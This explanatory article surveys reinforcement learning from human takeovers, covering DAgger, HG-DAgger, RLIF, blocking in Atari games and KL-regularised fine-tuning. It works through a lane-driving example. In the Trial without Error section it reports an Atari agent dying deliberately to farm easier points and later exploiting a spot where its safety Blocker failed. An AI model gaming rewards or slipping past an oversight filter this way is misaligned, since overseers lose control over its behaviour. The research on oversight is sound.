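# Reinforcement learning from human takeovers as a reward and constraint signal

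## What can a learning agent read from a human takeover?

Reinforcement learning from human takeovers is a way of training cars, robot arms and other machines while a person watches and can take control. That person is the *supervisor*, though in many simulated experiments a trained program fills this role. A *takeover* begins when the supervisor replaces the machine's action with their own, and it lasts one or more steps, until they hand control back. Safety drivers in self-driving cars take over to prevent crashes. These takeovers can also serve as training data with little extra effort, since the driver would have taken over anyway.

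It is less obvious what the machine should learn from a takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to slam on the brakes, but the better lesson is to avoid situations that require it.

### States, actions and values

In a simple example, a car can be at the centre of its lane, drifting, or at the edge. Each position is a *state* in which the learner, or *agent*, has to act. The agent has three *actions*. "Straight" moves the car one position outward, as if the road sloped gently toward the verge. "Steer back" moves it one position inward while it drives on, or keeps it at the centre if it is already there. "Stop" halts it. At the edge, the supervisor always takes over and returns the car to the centre.

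A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the standard model, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward, and a *discount*. The discount γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In the lane, γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

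Suppose an engineer sets a reward of 1 for every step on which the car moves along the road, whoever is steering. A car that always steers back collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while a car that always stops collects nothing.

The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with a correct table of Q-values for the best policy would only have to pick the highest entry in each state. Nobody hands it that table, so it has to estimate one, usually by the *temporal-difference update*. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward

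r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′),

that is, the reward it just got plus the discounted value of the best next move. Let every estimate start at 0, and let each update replace the old estimate outright. The first time the car steers back at the centre, the estimate becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The second time it becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, then 2.71, and so on up toward 10. Value travels backward in this way, from later steps to earlier ones, and so an event at the edge can come to change a choice that the agent makes at the centre. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network holds the estimates and training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides.

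Agents commonly store their past steps in a *replay buffer* and update from random samples of it. Each step records a state, action, reward and next state. *Off-policy* methods can learn from actions that another controller chose, whereas *on-policy* methods need fresh data from the policy they are improving. Off-policy methods are therefore better suited to learning from takeovers, because the buffer contains the supervisor's actions as well as those of the agent's earlier versions. Luo and colleagues chose an off-policy algorithm for this reason.

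The engineer's reward is flawed. A car that always drives straight also collects 10, because the supervisor keeps rescuing it and it keeps moving. One fix is to count the trouble separately as a *cost*, set a *budget* d for it, and find the policy with the highest discounted reward among those whose discounted cost is at most d. Suppose each arrival at the edge costs 1 and d is 0.5. The always-straight car reaches the edge on its second step, and this first arrival alone adds 0.9 to its discounted cost, which exceeds the budget.

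Algorithms often solve such a constrained problem by replacing the limit with an adjustable penalty. They maximise reward − λ × (cost − d), where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is never negative. The algorithm raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit d, which penalises takeovers more heavily, and lowers λ when the cost is below d. A simpler method uses a fixed penalty for each takeover, which a person sets in advance.

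### Copying the supervisor

An agent can also learn without rewards, by copying. *Behavioural cloning* fits a policy to recordings of a person doing the task. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, treat this as a least-squares problem, choosing the policy whose action in each recorded state is closest, on average, to the demonstrator's.

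The recordings lack the states that follow a mistake. A good driver keeps to the centre of the lane, so every recorded state is "centre" and the clone learns the steering that keeps the car there. If the clone once goes straight by mistake, the car starts drifting, a state for which the clone has no example, and its next action is unpredictable.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the extra cost of a clone's errors in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the chance that the clone errs at a step, measured in the states that the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be about Tε. But an error at any step can spoil all the steps after it, so the extra cost can reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 rather than 0.1. In some problems, the extra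 cost does grow with the square of T.

They also showed the effect in Super Tux Kart, a racing game where karts can fall off a track floating in space. A human expert steered, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from the game's images. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the controller's falls. The laps were nearly all alike and did not show it how to recover from its own mistakes.

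Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner drive. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state the learner visited. The learner then fits a new policy to these pairs and all the earlier data. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart never fell off the track.

With enough rounds and a well-behaved loss function, DAgger's extra cost is guaranteed to grow with uTε instead of T²ε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as after a small drift within a lane, u is small and the gain is large. If the mistake can't be repaired, as could happen with the same drift on a cliff road without a barrier, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the clone's.

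DAgger suits a tireless program better than a person. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that a 30-second robot task with 20 control steps a second leaves 600 states to label for each attempt, and the person has to guess the right motor command for each one afterward. Labelling is still difficult when the expert steers live, because a weighted random choice decides at every step whether the car follows the expert's action or the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that the driver experiences this as a lag in the controls, and that people who feel a lag change how they steer, which spoils the labels.

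In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the learner drives until the supervisor judges that the car has left the safe region. The supervisor then takes over, keeps uninterrupted control until the car is back in the safe region, and returns control to the learner. The rule that decides when a takeover happens is the *gate*, and in HG-DAgger it exists only in the supervisor's mind. What the supervisor does while in control is the *correction*, and only these steps are added to the training data.

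Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. All the methods started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labelled steps, and then went through five more rounds of roughly 2,000 labels each. On a real car driving among simulated obstacles, plain cloning led to one collision and six road departures, DAgger to one of each, and HG-DAgger to none of either. These results come from five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a sign of promise. In simulation, where they could test more, HG-DAgger again did better, learning faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the learner held control more of the time. They also note that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot spot danger and react to it quickly, a limit that applies to most learning from takeovers.

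### Four pieces of information

In one episode, the car starts at the centre of the lane and goes straight, which makes it drift. It goes straight again and reaches the edge. When it proposes "straight" a third time, the supervisor overrides it and steers inward until the car is centred. The record of this episode contains the moment of the takeover, the *rejected action* (the third "straight"), the correction, and the two earlier steps that the supervisor allowed.

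The timing of a takeover requires the least of the supervisor. Luo and colleagues observe that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, so their method, RLIF, learns from a negative reward on the step that led to the takeover and does not assume that the correction was good. It makes the milder assumption that people step in more often when the agent is doing badly. People also respond late, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, so it is not always clear which of the preceding actions the supervisor objected to.

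Kelly and colleagues found a second use for timing. Their learner is a group of neural networks, and the spread of the networks' outputs measures its doubt. HG-DAgger logs the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the log to get a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states below the threshold collided at about a twelfth of the rate of cars that started above it, and left the road at about a twentieth of the rate. Most other work ignores timing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) criticizes research on corrections generally for this, and proposes using timing as a clue to the person's goal.

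The rejected action, which looks like the plainest evidence of the four, never ran, so nobody observes what it would have led to. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, still label it as bad directly, by assigning it a low Q-value, and assign a high one to the correction. The rejected action may not even be what the supervisor objected to. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, note that a person overseeing a robot normally has to decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action, by guessing what it will do. In the lane example, the supervisor takes over at the edge whatever the car proposes, so if the car had proposed "steer back", the record would show a sensible action as rejected.

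Cloning methods treat the human's correction as the right action. *Q-OIL* (2026) measured how good corrections are, using optimal Q-values on about 40,000 steps of human control. The corrections scored worse than ordinary human demonstrations and did not consistently move the robot into better states. In the same states, the fully trained policy's actions scored at least as high as the human's. Corrections may score poorly partly because supervisors cannot see the agent's whole plan and so steer toward a different one. Corrections are still useful, since a poor recovery is better than a crash, but these results count against any method that can do no better than imitate them.

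Most of the record usually consists of steps that the supervisor let pass. Korkmaz and Bıyık, for instance, kept their simulated supervisor in control for less than 30% of the time, to match realistic use. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat these steps as "good enough": the expert might have acted differently but saw no need to step in. If that applied to every such step, going straight while drifting would also count as good enough, though it put the car at the edge. So they separate out the last stretch before each takeover and label it as bad. Someone has to choose how long that stretch is, and the right length depends on how quickly the supervisor reacts.

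*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides the field into methods that infer a negative reward from the fact of a takeover and methods that learn from the corrected behaviour. Individual methods mix the two more freely.

| Method | Moment of takeover | Rejected action | Correction | Steps let pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues) | Sets the doubt threshold only | No use | Target to copy | Discards them |
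| Intervention Weighted Regression (Mandlekar and colleagues) | Decides which steps get extra weight | No use | Target to copy, with extra weight | Keeps them, to stop the policy changing abruptly |
| Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer and colleagues) | Marks the steps just before it as bad | Counts among those bad steps | Target to copy | Good enough |
| RLIF (Luo and colleagues) | Negative reward on the step before | No use | Experience to learn from, not a target | Reward of zero |
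| Proxy Value Propagation (Peng and colleagues) | Sorts the data into two buffers | Low assigned value | High assigned value | Values reach them through temporal-difference updates |
| MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | Trains a model of when people step in | No use; a guess at what the person expected stands in for it | Target to copy | Evidence that the person was content |

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two other combinations used in robot systems. Sirius treats a takeover as a corrective label and as evidence of how far the human trusts the robot. HIL-SERL stores corrections both among the demonstrations and among the agent's own experience.

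### A layer that only blocks

None of this learning happens if the override only stops the bad action. For example, a filter between the agent and the wheels could substitute "steer back" whenever the car is drifting and the agent proposes "straight". The car would never reach the edge. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note more generally that human feedback that removes a bad action from the available ones biases the agent's action selection, not its policy.

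What the agent learns behind such a filter depends on which action the replay buffer stores. If the buffer stores the action the agent proposed, it records that going straight while drifting brought the car back to the centre and earned a reward of 1, so the agent will come to value "straight" exactly as highly as "steer back". If the buffer stores the action that reached the wheels, the agent gathers plenty of experience of steering back and none of going straight, so it has no evidence against going straight. In either case, the car may well drive to the edge once the filter is removed.

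## How does a takeover become a negative reward?

The obvious way to discourage an agent from proposing dangerous actions is to lower its reward whenever the supervisor blocks one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A person blocked dangerous actions before they reached the game, and the agent received a penalty for each one it proposed.

### Blocking and penalising in Atari games

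Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the supervisor would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. An Atari character's death is not unacceptable in this sense, so they chose outcomes to treat as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person who sees one of these coming can prevent it at the last moment without any skill at the game.

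For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of that step's reward. Each decision to block or allow an action helped train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

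Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker supervised them, the agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other Pong agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

The method worked less well in Road Runner, where agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, which has easier points than the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for a while. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong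 labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no supervision.

Saunders and colleagues also ran agents that received the penalty but whose actions were not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty above the highest total reward possible in an episode, so that an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

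The cause in Pong was *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to forget what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen no longer sees what happens there, and eventually has to repeat the mistake to relearn to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation by counting how often a trained agent still attempted a catastrophe behind the Blocker. While its network kept learning, it did so about once in 80 episodes. With the network frozen, the rate fell to about once in 330, and to zero if the agent also always picked its most probable action. Picking the most probable action without freezing the network did not help, so random exploration was not the main cause.

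Any method that learns from takeovers faces this problem, because takeovers become rarer as the agent improves. A replay buffer should help by keeping old penalties in the training data for a time. The Space Invaders agent had a buffer and still did not stop the penalized behavior, but its algorithm also capped the penalty at −1, too small to outweigh the rewards of a whole episode.

The bigger obstacle is labour. The time that a person must spend supervising is

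time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes the Blocker needs to see.

In Pong, human oversight took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. The number of observations per catastrophe was small only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, that number rose to about 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would need at least a year of human attention.

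### The takeover as the only reward

Saunders and colleagues kept the game's score as the main reward. Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, uses no task reward. It gives a step a reward of −1 if the supervisor takes over immediately after it, and 0 otherwise.

The buffer can start with a few demonstrations, all with reward 0. In each round of training, the agent acts while the supervisor watches, and the supervisor can take over several times in an episode, for a few steps each time. The algorithm then labels the new steps, adds them all, including the supervisor's, to the buffer, and trains the agent on the whole buffer. The underlying reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't change. Luo and colleagues use RLPD, an existing off-policy method that combines earlier data with fresh experience.

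In the lane episode, the second "straight" took the drifting car to the edge just before the takeover, so that step gets a reward of −1. The supervisor's steps back to the centre get 0. "Straight" while drifting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. "Steer back" while drifting returns the car to the centre without a takeover and is worth 0. "Straight" at the centre is also worth 0, because the car can still steer back on the next step.

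The update thus traces the penalty back to the last choice that could have prevented the takeover. If the road were so icy that nothing helped once the car was drifting, every action in that state would be worth −1, and "straight" at the centre would be worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. In the same way, a car can learn to avoid the situation that led its safety driver to slam on the brakes.

Other methods put the penalty on the overridden step itself, as Saunders and colleagues did. With a penalty of −1 and no other reward, every action the car proposes at the edge is worth −1, because the supervisor overrides them all. "Straight" while drifting is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and "steer back" is still worth 0, so the car makes the same choice under either rule. "Stop" is also worth 0, so the penalty gives the car no reason to drive rather than park.

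Luo and colleagues checked the idea on a 6-by-6 grid, which is small enough for exact calculation. The agent had to follow a particular route and learned only from takeovers. The values it learned differed from the true ones, but it preferred the correct actions along the route.

### A supervisor who judges better than they drive

For larger tests, Luo and colleagues built a simulated supervisor from two parts. An expert policy supplies the corrections, and a separate *reference value function*, an estimate of Q-values, judges the actions. This allows for a person who notices mistakes better than they correct them. At each step, the probability of a takeover is

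β if Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here δ is the supervisor's tolerance, and β is close to 1, such as 0.95. In practice, Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of about 3%. If the expert's action is worth 10, the supervisor takes over 95% of the time when the agent's action is worth less than 9.7, and 5% of the time otherwise. Even a perfect agent therefore has some takeovers.

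They also prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one:

loss ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

V*, V_ref and V_exp are the discounted total rewards that the best policy, the reference policy and the expert policy collect on the true task. ε measures how often the learned policy's action differs from the expert's or from the reference policy's, whichever is more often. The corresponding limit for DAgger has V* − V_exp instead of the minimum, so it doesn't improve when the expert is good at judging when to take over.

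If β is above 0.5, the supervisor is right more often than wrong, so the agent has the fewest takeovers when its action is within δ of the reference policy's in every state. It then loses at most δ on a fraction ε of its steps, for a discounted total of at most δε/(1 − γ). Suppose V* is 10, V_ref is 9.5, V_exp is 9, δ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 0.9. RLIF's loss is then at most (10 − 9.5) + 0.2 = 0.7, and DAgger's is at most (10 − 9) + 0.2 = 1.2.

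The proof assumes a stricter supervisor than the experiments use, one who takes over whenever the agent falls more than δ short of the reference policy. It also assumes that this supervisor would have no reason to take over from the expert. Together, these assumptions require the expert to be nearly as good as the reference policy in every state. The simulated supervisor in the experiments instead compares the agent with the expert, so an agent that exactly copied a terrible expert would trigger only the 5% of stray takeovers. The theory therefore doesn't explain RLIF's most striking experimental result, that a bad expert can train a good agent.

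### Does the timing carry the signal?

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: rotating a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs, and hopping. They trained experts of different quality for each. The table shows success rates in percent for the pen task and, for walking and hopping, scores on which 100 matches a reference expert. The "judged" takeovers follow the rule above, while "random" takeovers happen regardless of what the agent does. HG-DAgger's usual gate here triggers a takeover whenever the agent's action differs too much from the expert's.

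| Task | Expert level | RLIF, judged takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, usual gate | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen | 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker | 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| Walker | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
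| Hopper | 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 | 43 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

With a 20% expert on the walker, RLIF scored about 103 and HG-DAgger about 12. That gap exaggerates RLIF's advantage, because HG-DAgger did worse than plain cloning of the starting demonstrations, which scored 44. HG-DAgger copies the expert's corrections, and bad corrections can spoil good data. Copying worked well with a 110% expert, where HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored slightly higher than RLIF, though within the spread between runs.

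If RLIF learns from the timing of takeovers, it should do badly when takeovers are random. It does on the pen task, and on the walker with the 20% expert, where its score falls from 103 to 19. But on the hopper with a 40% expert it still scores 104, and in all six walker and hopper settings it beats HG-DAgger with its usual gate. Some of these results vary widely, such as the walker's score of 76 with the 70% expert, which has a standard deviation of 50.

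Random takeovers carry no information about how well the agent is doing, so it must be learning from something else, and the starting data are a likely source. The buffer began with 50 expert episodes for the pen and the hopper and 10 for the walker, all with reward 0, whereas the agent's own steps received the penalties. Even badly timed penalties would then favour behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. Luo and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a run without demonstrations would help to settle it.

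The results also depend heavily on the quality of the judge, the reference value function. For the walker results in the table, it came from data of a 110% expert. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one from a 60% expert, the score of the agent corrected by the 20% expert fell from 103 to 67, and with one from a 10% expert it fell to 34. So most of the useful information in the original result came from the judge. Even with the worst judge, the agent outscored the expert who corrected it.

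The learning algorithm matters too. When Luo and colleagues trained another algorithm, IQL (implicit Q-learning), on the same kind of takeover rewards, it averaged 43 on the pen, 38 on the walker and 27 on the hopper with judged takeovers, all lower than plain cloning.

A simulated judge might not behave like a person, so the RLIF experiments also included a real robot arm with a human supervisor. In one task, the arm used camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. In the other, it unfolded a piece of cloth by hooking it and pulling. The supervisor took over by touching a 3D mouse and handed back control by letting go. Training for each task started from five mediocre demonstrations. RLIF inserted the peg in 100% of trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets and computation, and unfolded the cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

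Those percentages come from 20 trials each, so the cloth result reflects a single failure. The episodes lasted at most five seconds, so a penalty could not come long after the mistake that caused the takeover. The supervisor was an expert user of the system, and people who supervise for longer or with less practice may time their takeovers differently.

### Adding the penalty to a task reward

With a task reward, parking is no longer as good as driving. In the lane example, suppose the car still earns 1 for every step on which it moves, but loses 10 at the first step of each takeover. A car that always steers back still collects 10, and a parked car still collects 0. A car that always goes straight also collected 10 before the penalty, but now its first takeover, on the third step, subtracts 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the supervisor needs two steps to centre the car, the next takeover comes on the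 seventh step and subtracts another 5.3, which makes the total negative. The long-run total is about −14.

Several driving studies use a penalty of this kind. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues set it to −10, the same as the penalty for a collision, and gave +10 for reaching the goal. They applied it only to the first step of a takeover, because the human's driving leads to the later states and the agent should not learn to avoid them. *Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning for End-to-end Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also adds a constant penalty at the moment of takeover.

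Wu and colleagues' method, PHIL, combines the penalty with training the policy to imitate the human's actions. It also samples steps from the replay buffer more often when the human's action has a much higher estimated Q-value than the agent's own, according to the agent's current Q-function. They tested PHIL in the CARLA driving simulator on a left turn across traffic that does not yield and on steering through a highway jam. To make comparisons repeatable, they replaced the human supervisor with a model trained on human driving.

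All the methods with human guidance learned the left turn faster than the same algorithm without it. The slowest of these penalised takeovers and stored the human's actions as experience but did not imitate them. PHIL matched the best final reward of the other methods in fewer than 50 episodes. The closest competitors also used a takeover penalty, so the difference between them and PHIL measures what the correction adds. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the penalty.

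Experiments with real people make the value of the penalty look more doubtful. For *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) put 40 participants in a driving simulator. Turning the steering wheel by more than five degrees started a takeover, and keeping it still for 0.2 seconds ended it. Ten licensed drivers helped train agents with three methods, over 500 episodes each. Two were versions of earlier methods that penalised takeovers. The third, Hug-DRL, imitated a correction more strongly the more it seemed to improve on the agent's own action, and relied less on corrections as training went on.

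During training, both penalty-based methods earned more reward than an agent trained without human help. On test roads that none of the agents had seen, the penalty-based methods completed 76.9% and 65.3% of the tests, while the unaided agent completed 84.6% and Hug-DRL completed all of them. The penalty may not have caused the poor test results, since these methods also used the corrections differently, but it didn't guarantee good driving on new roads.

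Training reward averaged −0.48 with participants who had not practised on the simulator and −0.21 with those who had. The difference was not statistically significant, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the method has no specific skill requirement. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Spreading the blame over several steps

A penalty on a single step assumes that the supervisor reacts at once. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads the penalty over the agent's last three steps before the takeover. The final step loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03 and the earliest 0.018, because it is less certain that earlier steps had anything to do with the takeover. Only the first two takeovers of an episode count, so an episode can lose at most about 0.2 in takeover penalties, against a reward of 10 for success and −2 for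 failure. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, treated one takeover as no better than a crash. That could punish an agent heavily for a cautious supervisor's needless takeover, whereas the penalties in *Res-HIL* are small enough that the task reward dominates.

Res-HIL starts with a fixed policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and trains a second network to make small adjustments to its actions. The second network learns from the sparse task reward, takeover penalties and direct imitation of the supervisor's corrections. The researchers tested Res-HIL on a real robot arm with five tasks, including inserting pegs, fitting a lid into an opening and routing a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in. After at most 45 minutes of training, Res-HIL succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials on each task and beat a policy cloned from 100 demonstrations on all five.

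Iavorskaia and colleagues also removed one component at a time, on the easier of two peg tasks. The full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the takeover penalty, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes, was still improving, and needed the supervisor's help throughout. So even a small penalty greatly shortened training. With the penalty but without imitation of the corrections, success reached only 20% in 30 minutes.

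## Does avoiding takeovers teach the task?

With only a takeover penalty, a parked car in the lane example scores as well as one that drives well. Learning from takeovers is most useful when nobody can write a task reward that distinguishes the two cars. In *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) work out how much the takeovers leave undetermined and use a policy the machine already has to determine the rest.

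They study the *emergency stop*, the simplest kind of takeover, in which the supervisor presses a button that halts the machine and ends the episode. The agent has no correction to copy, so it learns only that it should not have carried on as it was.

### The policies that avoid takeovers

Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor takes over when the agent takes action a in state s. In the lane, φ is 1 for "straight" while drifting and 0 for everything else. Let d(s, a) be the share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting less because of the discount:

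d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The takeover rate, meaning here the discounted share of steps that lead to a takeover, is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a).

The takeover rate is linear in the visit shares d. If the supervisor needs two steps to centre the car, the always-straight car goes straight while drifting on its second step and every fourth step after that, which gives a takeover rate of 0.26. A car that always steers back has a rate of 0. A car that flips a coin at the start of the trip to choose between these two habits has a rate of 0.13, halfway between the two rates.

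Some sets of visit shares are impossible, because a car can be drifting only as often as something makes it drift. These restrictions are linear too, so the possible shares form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners like a cube, but usually in more dimensions. The takeover rate varies over the polytope as height varies over a cube, whose lowest part is a corner, an edge or a whole side, depending on how the cube is tilted. Each of these is a *face*. The policies with the fewest takeovers always make up a face of the polytope, and they all receive the same penalty.

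The lane's polytope has five corners. One is the car that always goes straight. In the other four, the car always steers back, weaves out and back, goes straight once and then parks, or parks immediately, and none of these causes a takeover. Any mixture of these four also has a takeover rate of 0.

The size of the face depends on when the supervisor takes over. If the supervisor takes over at any departure from the best policy, the face contains only that policy, and avoiding takeovers is the same as doing the task. Most policies remain if the supervisor objects only to a single action in a single state. With ten states and three actions in each, for example, there are 59,049 ways to assign one action to every state, and 39,366 of them avoid the forbidden action.

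People who supervise machines are usually somewhere in between. Pronovost and colleagues describe a robot that is about to hit a wall, one that has taken a wrong but harmless path, and one that is stuck. All three are doing badly, but a supervisor who cares mainly about safety might stop only the first.

### Measuring informativeness

The number of remaining policies matters less than how much they differ on the true task reward, r*. Pronovost and colleagues therefore look at the largest gap in reward between any two policies d and d′ on the face:

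max |Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) × r*(s, a)| ≤ ε.

If this holds, every policy on the face is within ε of the best one there, so it doesn't matter which one the agent ends up with. The smaller ε is, the higher the *informativeness* of the takeovers.

The engineer's reward is 1 for each step on which the car moves. With this reward, ε in the lane example is 1, the worst possible value, because the face contains both a car that always moves and one that never does. If the supervisor also took over whenever the car stopped, only the steady car, the weaving car and mixtures of the two would remain. These all earn 1 per step, so ε would be 0 even though the face would still contain infinitely many policies.

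The formula compares the remaining policies only with one another. A supervisor who took over whenever the car moved would leave only the policy of staying parked, and ε would again be 0. So a small ε is reassuring only if the supervisor hasn't ruled out the good policies.

When ε is large, no rule for choosing a policy from the face can be right for every task. Whatever policy the rule picks, another policy on the face visits some state and action more or less often. A reward that depends only on that state and action, with the right sign, makes the second policy better. The missing information about the task has to come from something other than the takeovers.

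### Staying close to an earlier policy

Most machines that people supervise already have a policy, the *prior*, which might come from cloning, training in simulation or hand-written rules. Pronovost and colleagues' algorithm, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalises takeovers and also penalises the agent for moving away from the prior, π₀. It maximises the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀),

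where ω is a weight and KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in a state are from the prior's:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a|s) × log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)).

The negative KL divergence equals the average of log π₀(a|s) over the agent's actions plus the *entropy* of the new policy, which is higher the more evenly the policy spreads its choices. The second penalty, on distance from the prior, is therefore the same as a reward of ω × log π₀(a|s) for each action, with a bonus for varied behaviour. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also interpret a KL penalty as a reward in *Residual Policy Gradient*.

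Suppose a cloned policy for the lane chooses "steer back" with probability 0.6, "straight" with 0.3 and "stop" with 0.1 in every state. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The takeover penalty did not distinguish "steer back" from "stop" while the car was drifting, but now steering back scores −0.51 and stopping scores −2.30. The table ranks the four corners that have no takeovers by their discounted average of the new reward per step.

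| Policy | True reward | Log-probability under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Always steer back | 1 | −0.51 |
| Weave out and back | 1 | −0.88 |
| Go straight once, then park | 0.1 | −2.19 |
| Park immediately | 0 | −2.30 |

The prior was learned without the true reward, but it ranks both driving policies above both parking policies because the person it copied drove more often than they stopped.

In the lunar lander experiments, ω is 0.001. At that weight, a car that parks forever loses a total of about 0.02 for departing from the prior, but it can lose up to 1 for a single takeover, so the prior does little more than break ties. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as ω shrinks toward zero, the solution approaches the policy that maximizes the log-probability reward plus entropy among those with the fewest takeovers.

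The entropy bonus makes this solution a mixture of actions. In the lane, it steers back on 89% of drifting steps and stops on the other 11%. The supervisor's objection has removed going straight, but the occasional stops from the prior remain. Pronovost and colleagues test their policies by always taking the preferred action, which in the lane would be to steer back.

They also prove that for any positive ω the tuned policy has a lower takeover rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate is already as low as possible. The prior's KL penalty is zero, so a policy that differs from it can do better on the objective only by having fewer takeovers.

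Whether fewer takeovers mean better performance depends on the supervisor. Pronovost and colleagues show that a small first step of training brings the policy closer to an expert's if the supervisor takes over from the agent more often than they would from the expert. The lane supervisor meets this condition. A supervisor who takes over at random doesn't, because they would take over from both equally often. A supervisor who takes over whenever the task is about to be finished doesn't either, because the expert would reach that point more often than the agent.

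### Residual Q-learning

RIFT's objective needs an algorithm that can combine a new reward with a policy whose own reward is unknown. Pronovost and colleagues use one from Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Residual Q-Learning*. It assumes that the prior is the best policy for some unknown reward r plus an entropy bonus of weight α. Such a policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so

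Q(s, a) = α × log π₀(a|s) + a number that depends only on the state.

The prior's probabilities show how much better one action is than another in the same state. With α = 1, steering back into the lane has a value 1.79 higher than stopping.

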